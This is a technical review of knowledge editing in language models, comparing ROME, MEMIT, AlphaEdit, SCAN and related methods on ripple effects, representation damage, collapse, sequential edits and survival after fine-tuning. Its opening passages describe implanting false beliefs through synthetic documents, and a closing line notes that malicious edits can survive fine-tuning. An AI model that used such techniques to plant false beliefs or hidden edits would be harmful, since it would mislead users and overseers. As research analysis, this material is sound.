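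The documents work best if they agree with one another and state the fact clearly. Consistency and clarity mattered more than realism in experiments that started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Documents that seemed to come from unreliable sources worked about as well as those from credible ones. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mainly in a test that gives the model highly technical text.

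In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the experimenters generated 10,000 documents for each of 25 facts, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained a separate model on each set. They compared this with a method that takes less compute, which trains a model to accept any fact placed in a special section of its prompt. This method worked better than ordinary prompting, but unlike the separately trained models, the resulting model often abandoned the fact when a user disputed it over several turns.

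Training on documents differs from ROME in both the method and the information supplied. ROME receives a single statement and fits the update to one subject's key. Thousands of documents can state the fact in both directions, refer to the subject by descriptions, and spell out what follows from the fact. If a document about an Eiffel Tower in Rome also mentions the Italian trains that take visitors there, the model may have learned a correct answer about trains from the document instead of inferring it. To show that the model integrates the fact, researchers would have to test consequences that appear in none of the documents.

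### What a learned fact would do

Unedited models also get multi-step questions wrong, so a perfect score is the wrong standard for an edit. For each of six models, Biran and colleagues collected between 202 and 595 two-step questions that the model got wrong even though it answered the question for each step correctly. In MQuAKE, the unedited GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5% of the multi-step questions correctly.

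This weakens the case against ROME but doesn't remove it, because ROME's 7.4% is still far below 40.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The training text may directly associate *WALL-E* with Emeryville, which would let the unedited model skip the intermediate steps, but no such text associates the film with Beijing. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude these shortcuts by removing queries that the model could answer without the original subject or without the first relation. For instance, they dropped a query if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". Zhong and colleagues checked that GPT-J knows each fact, but that check doesn't exclude shortcuts.

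The same problem affects reversed questions. Training text states the Eiffel Tower's location in both directions, so a model can answer both questions without inferring one answer from the other, but a ROME edit supplies the new fact in only one direction.

A fair baseline would therefore be a new fact that the model learns through ordinary training, from text with the same limited information as the edit. One copy of the model would learn the fact this way and another would receive it through ROME. Researchers would match the copies for how confidently they state the fact, then ask both for consequences that neither has seen. They would also have to decide which consequences should follow, because a rational reader of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could revise other beliefs in more than one way.

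## What small models with known facts show

Nobody can list every fact that a large model's training text stated or implied. When such a model gives a wrong answer after an edit, the cause could be the edit, weak reasoning, or training text that directly stated a consequence of the old fact. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing a world, generating text about it, and training a small model on that text alone. They know which facts the model has seen and which they held back, and they can check before the edit whether the model draws a given inference. They can also work out the right answers after the edit, but only if they have a rule for how one change affects other beliefs.

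### What an edit request leaves open

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. They argue that an edit request often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, for example, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Some philosophers propose choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

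The right conclusion also depends on a model's other beliefs, so we can't call an edited model's answer irrational without knowing them. An editing method also receives only a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", while a person reading it could ask who wrote it and on what evidence. Even if the new fact is certain, its consequences may be only probable. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could disagree about how much.

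Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome raises the same problem, because the edit doesn't specify whether the tower was moved there or always stood there. Old photographs of it beside the Seine would be genuine in the first case and fake in the second. Whether an edit counts as integrated therefore depends on the standard used. One option is to test only consequences that hold on every reasonable reading, such as the tower being in Italy, as RippleEdits and MQuAKE roughly do. Another is to compare the edited fact with one learned in training, which doesn't require a theory of rational belief.

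Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that an edit could revise. A model trained on text by many authors may reproduce their various views without having a single view of its own. Its training text was also fixed, so it never had to learn how to revise a belief. There is little reason to expect a few gradient steps on one sentence to produce a rational revision. If an edited model doesn't also change its answers about facts that follow from the edit, the cause could therefore be the editing method or the model's general lack of coherence.

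### A Bayesian reasoner as the standard

Hase and colleagues built a dataset with known dependencies between facts to obtain an explicit standard. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and linked ten relations in five pairs so that, for example, where people studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. For each fact they generated ten sentences, at least six of which gave the true object. An 83-million-parameter transformer trained on this corpus memorized more than 90% of the facts.

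They fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus by counting how often each object occurred. To predict the occupation $o_d$ of a subject $s$, this model averages over the schools $o_u$ that the subject may have attended:

$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone attended school A and a 10% chance that they attended school B, and that 70% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are architects. The probability that the person is an architect is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. The Bayesian model treats an edit as new evidence, with just enough weight to raise the probability of the new object to 95%. An edit that changes the person's school to B therefore lowers the probability that they are an architect to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13%.

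Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by training rank-one changes to the second matrices of its MLPs. They describe this method as extremely similar to ROME, although it doesn't use ROME's formula. The table covers edits that change the Bayesian model's most probable answer to the dependent question. Accuracy is how often the transformer's answer matches the new one, and the error is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

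| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Edited relation, other subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, other subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The transformer learned the edited fact almost perfectly, but it hardly ever updated the facts that depended on it. For example, an edit to where Grace Stone Coates studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. When the correct answers to dependent facts changed, accuracy on them fell from 97% to 1%, about what a model that ignored the edit would score. Over all edits, including those that should leave the dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76%.

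This standard is debatable, however. The Bayesian model treats the sentences about Coates's occupation as evidence only about what graduates of her school do, not about Coates herself. This is correct in the invented world, where each such sentence is a fresh draw from the school's distribution. But a reader who had seen several sentences calling her a producer could reasonably still believe them after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a different Bayesian model could be chosen. Their results also don't show whether the unedited transformer could infer an unstated occupation from a school. If it couldn't, the failure is little evidence about the edit.

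### Damage to the geometry of known facts

An edit can also destroy knowledge it was not meant to change. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this with 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circles, each in a different random order. Each circle has eight relations, which link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations, leaving out some facts but including their reverses. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, did equally well on those left out, and correctly answered 79% to 94% of new combinations of two relations.

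The model's internal vectors reflected the structure of this world. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the output of the second attention layer for all entities under one relation, the points formed a ring in the same order as the circle. They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour and measured the distortion by

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|_F}$$

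where $D$ is the matrix of distances between the vectors of every pair of entities, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They call this distortion representation shattering.

The table shows the average effect of a single edit, by the number of steps on the circle between the old and new objects. It covers only facts from a circle that the edit was meant neither to change nor to preserve. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

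| Steps from old to new object | Recall, ROME | Two relations, ROME | $R$, ROME | Recall, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −6.7 | 1.84 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −74.9 | 21.89 | −47.5 |
| 3 | −76.1 | −81.4 | 26.52 | −59.6 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −80.6 | 28.68 | −66.1 |

The values of $R$ are probably percentages, since even collapsing all the entities into a single point would give a ratio of only 1. Edits that corrected a mistake also did damage, and those made with ROME lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these corrective edits, $R$ accounted for about 90% of the variance in the loss of accuracy.

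Even in this world, an edit request doesn't fully specify what else should change. If entity 1's next neighbour changes from 2 to 3, entity 2 could swap places with 3, move elsewhere, or drop out of the circle. But nothing on the other circles should change, so the losses there are clearly damage.

It is less clear that the distorted geometry causes the losses. Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry, but do not claim a formal proof. A more distant object probably also requires a longer residual $r$ and therefore a larger update, which could explain both the distortion and the lost accuracy. Comparing ROME edits with random rank-one updates of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

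### When an edit does carry over

In other small models, editing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 27 transformers on invented families. For half of the families, they withheld all statements about fathers and mothers, though a model could infer these from the remaining relations. Every model memorized its training facts, but only some inferred the withheld ones. Many had the reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". The only models without it were some of those trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

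Kim and colleagues compared a model that had escaped the curse with one that had not. In the first, a single matrix $M_r$ per relation was enough to tell whether person $o$ stood in relation $r$ to person $s$:

$$s^\top M_r\, o \approx 1 \ \text{if the fact is true, and} \approx 0 \ \text{otherwise}$$

Since $s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$, the transposed matrix represents the reverse relation. The matrices identified the right person with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers on families not used to fit them, against a chance rate of one in three. No such structure appeared in the model with the reversal curse.

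The researchers then edited the models to give a woman a new husband, fine-tuning one layer's second MLP matrix, which is a simpler method than ROME. Both kinds of model almost always named the new husband, but only those without the reversal curse also named the woman as his wife and treated him as the father of her children. Across models, the best accuracy of the fitted matrices explained 94% of the variance in how well edits carried over to related facts. This correlation doesn't prove that the matrix structure is responsible, because a model that can reverse facts before an edit might also do so afterwards, whatever mechanism it uses.

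The answer in the family experiment also counts as correct only because the training data always make a mother's husband the father of her children. In real life, a woman's new husband doesn't become the father of the children she already has.

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) varied the architecture instead. The models answered two-step questions about invented facts after a ROME-style edit to the first step. Niu counted only cases where the edit succeeded and the model had answered the question correctly before the edit. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer implied by the edit, over five training runs.

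| Architecture | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.4% | 0.0–3.3% |
| Transformer that repeats the same layers | 12.9% | 3.9–29.7% |
| Standard transformer with a shared memory | 81.0% | 71.3–95.5% |
| Repeated layers with a shared memory | 86.3% | 77.8–91.9% |

The shared memory is a separate store that the model reads at three points while processing a question. It probably has an advantage because the model learns to use what it reads at one point to look up the next fact in the same store. An edit that changes the first reading then also changes the next lookup. A standard transformer has no shared store, so it needs the fact for the second step to be in a later layer, as the account of late lookups in large models also suggests.

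However, the standard transformer is a poor test of this explanation. In all five runs it failed on two-step questions of a kind absent from its training, so it had probably memorized the answers it got right. If so, it was not using the first step to infer those answers, and an edit to that step would not be expected to change them. The transformer with repeated layers is a better test because it learned to answer some new combinations, yet edits to it rarely carried over. Niu did not search those models for a better place to edit, so one may exist.

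### From small models to large ones

The same editing method produced the right consequences in one of the family models and almost none in another, so the method isn't always the cause when an edit's consequences fail to follow. A large model's poor score on ripple effects could likewise reflect how the model learned its facts. But Kim and colleagues did not check whether large pretrained models contain the matrix structure they found, and Niu makes no claim about models trained on natural language.

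The amount of damage is much harder to extrapolate. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowered specificity on CounterFact by less than three points, whereas an edit only two steps away in the circle model lowered performance by 67 points on facts it should not have changed. The size of the layer may be part of the reason. By the interference formula, an edit with a typical key gives the stored keys a root-mean-square coefficient of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of hidden units in the MLP. The circle model's residual stream has 24 dimensions. If its MLP has the usual four hidden units per dimension, the coefficient is about 0.10, compared with about 0.013 for GPT-2 XL, whose MLP layers have 6,400 hidden units each.

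Nishi and colleagues also looked for shattering in pretrained models. They used ROME to change the country GPT-2 XL assigned to each of 25 European cities, once to the country closest to the old one in the model's representation and once to the farthest. On average, $R$ was only 15% higher for the farthest country than for the closest, whereas in the circle model it was about 15 times as high for the most distant edits as for the nearest. The cities and countries also didn't form a clear tree in GPT-2 XL's representation, so it is uncertain what structure an edit could have shattered.

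They found a clearer structure in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to make the model give answers that were one, two or three months too early to questions such as "Which month comes eight months after January?" The ring became more distorted as the error grew, and accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined. The ring also broke up in Mamba, which has a different architecture. *ManiEdit* (2026) cites this work to support an editing method designed to preserve such geometry. But each version of the Llama experiment used 36 edits in succession, and counting months is a calculation as much as a recalled fact, so the results give little indication of what one ordinary factual edit does to a large model.

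None of these studies tests whether the old fact survives the edit. Such a test needs a control copy of the model that never learned the fact, and researchers could easily train one when the model is small.

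## What repeated edits do to the model

A single ROME edit lowers GPT-2 XL's specificity by less than three points on average, but a few edits do far more damage. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made CounterFact edits one at a time, always starting from the original model. After each edit they measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, less than 0.4% of the dataset in each case.

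In the worst case, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 44.6% to zero. Many of these edits look harmless, such as one that changes the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM.

The usual scores can miss such a collapse. After an edit that assigned the Apple product Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL's perplexity was above 6,000, but the model still passed the check on an unrelated fact. After an edit that placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto, the model failed the same check, although its perplexity was unchanged.

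### Two versions of the key

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these "disabling edits" to ROME's original code, which doesn't match the published formula. The formula uses $k_*$, the key averaged over random prefixes, throughout. The code also uses $k_o$, the key for the same prompt without a prefix:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_o}$$

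The bare key has replaced $k_*$ in the residual and in one of its two places in the denominator. Multiplying the update by $k_o$ shows that the edited layer returns exactly $v_*$ for the bare prompt, so the edit still passes the test of efficacy. For any other key, however, the interference coefficient is now

$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_o^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive because $C^{-1}$ is positive definite. The denominator in the mixed version isn't guaranteed to be positive. If the two keys differ enough, this denominator comes close to zero and the update becomes very large.

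The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. Keep $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 3)$, and let the bare key be $k_o = (0.6, 1)$. The denominator drops from 2/3 to 1/15, and the edited matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10&-5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-5&3\\20&-9\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps $k_o$ to (0, 3) as intended, but it maps $k_*$ to (−5, 20). The stored key (0, 1), which should return (0, 1), now returns (3, −9). With the correct formula it returned (0.5, −0.5).

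Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found and measured the same mismatch. The denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, and 12.78 and 0.04 in GPT-J. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two in these models, so the small denominators account for nearly all of the excess.

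They also explained that so few facts are affected because, in almost all of the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J cases, the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its internal vectors look very different from those at later positions. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from the start, so $k_*$ is an ordinary key while $k_o$ is a first-token key. Llama 2 avoids this problem because it places a special token before every input, and it also collapses on such prompts if that token is missing. Llama 2's 21 cases have subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

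Gupta and colleagues' correction, r-ROME, uses $k_*$ everywhere. When Yang and colleagues tested this correction on the collapse cases, the highest perplexity in GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 70.7. But most of the edits now failed, with an efficacy of 5.2% in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama 2. The test prompt still begins with the subject and so produces $k_o$, which barely overlaps with $k_*$, so the edited layer returns nearly its old output. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised efficacy to between 91% and 100%, but success on paraphrases was still only 17% to 33%. For these subjects, whether the model gives the new answer can depend on whether text comes before the name.

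### Damage that accumulates

Correcting the formula prevents sudden collapse but not gradual damage. The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model and then with all 5,000 made in sequence to one copy. The last column shows the average probability of the correct object minus that of the false one for neighbouring subjects, in percentage points.

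| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Neighbours' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% | 10.3 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 26.0 |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% | −0.1 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 0.2 |

With r-ROME, the model keeps most of the new facts, but the correct objects for neighbouring subjects are now barely more probable than the new ones. These scores are also lenient. After edits with the original code, a model that can no longer produce meaningful text still has an efficacy of 62%, because the score only compares two objects and one of them has to be more probable.

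The algebra of a single edit explains much of this. After $n$ ROME edits to the same matrix, the output for a key $k$ is

$$W_n k = W_0 k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(k)\, r_i$$

where $\alpha_i(k)$ is the key's interference coefficient for edit $i$ and $r_i$ is that edit's residual. Each term can be small while the sum is not. For GPT-2 XL, a typical coefficient of about 0.013 would give a total shift of 0.13 residual lengths after 100 edits, 0.4 after 1,000 and 0.9 after 5,000, if the residuals have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions. If they partly agree in direction, the shift grows faster, up to in proportion to the number of edits.

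Edited facts are subject to the same interference. ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text before the first edit and never adds the keys of the facts it has installed, so later edits can push an earlier subject's output away from its $v_*$. The oldest edits are pushed the most times. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for 100 edits made to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch fell sharply as the others were added, and the later batches had lower success as soon as they were made.

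MEMIT has a further problem when edits are applied in sequence. Changing one edited layer alters the keys that reach the next, so a covariance estimated on the original model describes the current keys less accurately as edits accumulate. ROME avoids this because it edits only one matrix, and everything before that matrix stays the same.

### Growth of the edited matrix

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked the L1 norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, which measures the total size of the matrix's weights. Over a sequence of zsRE edits, the norm rose by 317% with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT. By the triangle inequality, ROME's accumulated update was therefore at least 3.17 times as large as the original matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the norm of the layers they checked by at most 0.27%.

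They also collected the layer's output vectors for 200 prompts from an unrelated task. When they projected these vectors onto two dimensions, a straight line could mostly separate the original model's vectors from the edited model's. Setting more of the update's columns to zero moved the two groups back together. This links the drift to the size of the update, but zeroing columns also removes part of the edits, so the result doesn't show that a smaller update can store the same facts.

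Their method, Editing Anchor Compression (EAC), is meant to achieve that. Halfway through the optimization of $v_*$, it scores each coordinate by the product of its value and its gradient. It keeps the coordinates with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and continues training with a penalty on the vector's size. Xu and colleagues report that this preserved over 70% of GPT-2 XL's and Llama 3 8B's performance on four general tasks, though performance still declined when the number of edits was high. For single edits with ROME on Llama 3, EAC lowered success on CounterFact paraphrases from 36% to 32% and raised specificity from 78% to 88%.

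The effect of repeated edits depends on which facts are edited as well as how many. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in sequence to Llama 2 7B. With ordinary CounterFact facts, ROME left the model's perplexity almost unchanged at 37.5, and MEMIT raised it to 99.8. With the 107 facts that had caused a collapse in at least one model, both methods made Llama 2 7B collapse.

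### How far newer methods help

AlphaEdit should suffer less from accumulation, because it projects each update away from a set of preserved keys and also penalizes changes at the keys of earlier edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured efficacy on zsRE for increasing numbers of edits, which allows a comparison with MEMIT:

| Model | Method | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
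|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 99.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86.0% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 93.2% | 84.3% |

AlphaEdit has a large advantage in two of the models at 1,000 edits, but at 10,000 the advantage remains only in Llama 2. One likely reason is that the null space is finite. Each new fact uses up some of the directions that the preserved keys leave free, and the penalty for disturbing earlier edits makes the remaining directions harder to use.

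*CrispEdit* changes what the projection protects. *CrispEdit* (2026) treats editing as an optimization problem with a limit on how much the model's capabilities may change. Near the original weights, that change is approximately quadratic in the update. For a single matrix it is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g^\top \Delta k)^2\right]$$

where $k$ is a key from the reference text and $g$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to the layer's output. AlphaEdit requires $\Delta k$ itself to be about zero for the preserved keys. CrispEdit also allows the output to change, provided that the change lies in a direction with little effect on the predictions. It restricts edits to these low-curvature directions and finds them with K-FAC, an approximation that estimates the statistics of $k$ and $g$ separately and so remains practical for models with billions of parameters. The approach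 gives an edit more room than AlphaEdit does, but it can protect only the capabilities that the reference text exercises.

SCAN doesn't edit the weights at all. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each fact, they trace which features contribute to the old object and keep those that are active at the last subject token. They then train new output vectors $\hat f_i$ for these features so that the model produces the new object. The difference from the original vectors $f_i$, weighted by each feature's activity $z_i$, goes into the residual stream:

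$$\Delta h = \sum_i z_i\,(\hat f_i - f_i)$$

SCAN adds this vector only if the features selected for the current prompt overlap enough with those stored for the edit. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits, with batches of 100 for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. GRACE is an older method that stores replacement vectors and applies one whenever the model's internal state is close enough to a stored key.

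| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 5.0% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| | AlphaEdit | 55.4% | 18.4% | 32.6% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | MEMIT | 9.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.9% | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
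| | AlphaEdit | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| | GRACE | 100% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| | SCAN | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

These scores are not comparable with the original CounterFact figures. Unedited models usually score above 10% on the paraphrase test when it only compares two probabilities, so GRACE's near-zero scores imply a stricter measure. The results for the rival methods also come from Liu and colleagues, who developed SCAN. They report that SCAN still preserved performance on six general benchmarks after 3,000 edits, including tests of school mathematics and academic knowledge, while MEMIT's accuracy on them fell towards zero after 2,000.

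### Preserved ability and integration

SCAN's preserved abilities don't show that the model has absorbed the new facts, because a method can preserve general ability by doing nothing on most prompts. GRACE is the clearest example: it keeps nearly all unrelated knowledge intact, but the model almost never recalls the new fact when the prompt is worded differently from the edited one.

SCAN generalizes far better, but it preserves ability for a similar reason. If the features don't match, the model runs as it did before the edit. SCAN keeps all the original weights, including whatever they store about the old object, so it is by construction an override in the sense used for single edits.

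For methods that do change the weights, preserved ability shows that the updates interfere little with the computations behind the benchmarks. Integration would require the model to use the new facts when answering other questions, which tests of mathematics or reading comprehension don't measure. Loss of ability is stronger evidence about integration, because a model that can no longer write coherent text can't draw conclusions from an edited fact either. Low interference is therefore necessary for integration but not sufficient.

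### Answers that the model has to write itself

Many studies of editing score a model under conditions that no user could provide. *The Mirage of Model Editing* compares this practice with ordinary question answering. The most questionable condition is teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct answer token by token. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model gets "Wilhelm" before it has to predict "Conrad", even if its own first word was wrong. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer.

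Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets, and edited only facts that the model had answered incorrectly. They then removed the artificial conditions one by one. The table shows results for single r-ROME edits to Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions, with and without task instructions in the prompt. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

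| Test conditions | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, score by matching tokens | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini judges the answer | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Model continues until it stops by itself | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Performance drops most when the model is allowed to continue past the answer. It often gives the right answer and then spoils it, for example by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or by writing that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME's loss function may encourage this because it rewards a high probability for the new object but includes nothing about the text that should follow. The edit may not be the only cause, though, since Llama 3 8B is a base model that wasn't trained as an assistant, and such models tend to keep writing after an answer anyway.

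Other methods fare much worse. Across three models, with five or six methods tested on each, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual conditions to 38.9% under realistic ones. GRACE's success on Llama 3 fell from 99.9% to 1.8%. GRACE also has perfect efficacy in Liu and colleagues' table, so SCAN's perfect efficacy may not hold under realistic conditions either.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. In Llama 3, realistic success was 0.1% for r-ROME and zero for MEMIT, and the models also lost nearly all the unrelated facts in the test. A form of fine-tuning did best on the edited facts, with 22.9% in Llama 3 and an average of 40.5% across three models, but it also lost most unrelated facts. MEMIT did better with larger batches and best with all the edits in a single batch, but no method tested in batches exceeded 30% for 1,000 edits to Llama 3.

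These results seem to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found that GPT-J retained 97.9% of 5,000 r-ROME edits. Differences in scoring explain only part of the gap. Even with teacher forcing, r-ROME's success after 1,000 edits was between 3% and 11% in Yang and colleagues' three models, while in GPT-J the new objects still led the old ones by 72 percentage points on average. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the facts or the settings, so the number of edits one model can safely take doesn't predict the number for another.

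### Edits after further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. Cheng and colleagues edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits. The table shows efficacy for 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. LoRA trains small low-rank additions to the weights, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

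| Model | Method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Whether an edit survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the model and the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's edits but removed most of those in Llama 2. In many settings, fine-tuning also weakened edits more when the model had more of them. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered efficacy from 96.6% to 66.5%.

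AlphaEdit's edits were often the more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite the null space because the training loss doesn't depend on it. This explanation is doubtful for plain gradient descent, which changes a matrix only along the keys that occur in the training data, so it shouldn't directly change an edit stored in directions those keys don't use. LoRA and common optimizers don't follow this rule strictly. It seems more likely that fine-tuning changes the keys. AlphaEdit's edits depend on the small part of the subject's key that lies in the null space, and a modest change in earlier layers could remove that part.

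They also found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model, which fits this account. The edited matrices keep their exact values in that experiment, so the update is still in the weights when the new answer disappears, but the rest of the network no longer triggers it or responds to it. Conversely, some failed MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL began to succeed after full fine-tuning, although the training data was unrelated to them.

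Fine-tuning also moved the models' activations further than editing did, even though Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changes the norm of the weights. A matrix can change a lot while its norm stays the same, so norm growth is a useful warning sign in sequential editing but a poor general measure of drift.

The survival rates alone don't show that edited facts are more fragile than learned ones, since fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts from its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves many edits working, so it isn't a reliable way to remove a malicious one.

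### One edit, hundreds and thousands

A single r-ROME edit should leave the model's general abilities intact and produce the new answer for most prompts that name the subject. Measuring perplexity on 50 sentences takes little compute and can check for collapse. Checking the edit's efficacy requires a separate test in which the model writes full answers, including to prompts that begin with the subject.

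The effect of hundreds of edits depends on the model. Llama 2 tolerated 107 ordinary ROME edits with almost no change in perplexity, but Llama 3 had begun to lose its first MEMIT edits by the time it had received 100. Each new batch therefore requires retesting the old edits. Keeping a copy of the original weights makes it possible to reinstall all the facts in one MEMIT batch, which did less damage than adding them in sequence.

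None of these results justifies relying on thousands of edits to a model's weights without extensive tests on that model. Even in the favourable case, GPT-J with r-ROME, neighbouring facts scored barely higher than false ones after editing. Methods that keep the edits outside the weights avoid this damage, but they work only when the trigger matches the prompt. If the model also needs fine-tuning, that should come first, and the edits should be applied and tested afterwards.
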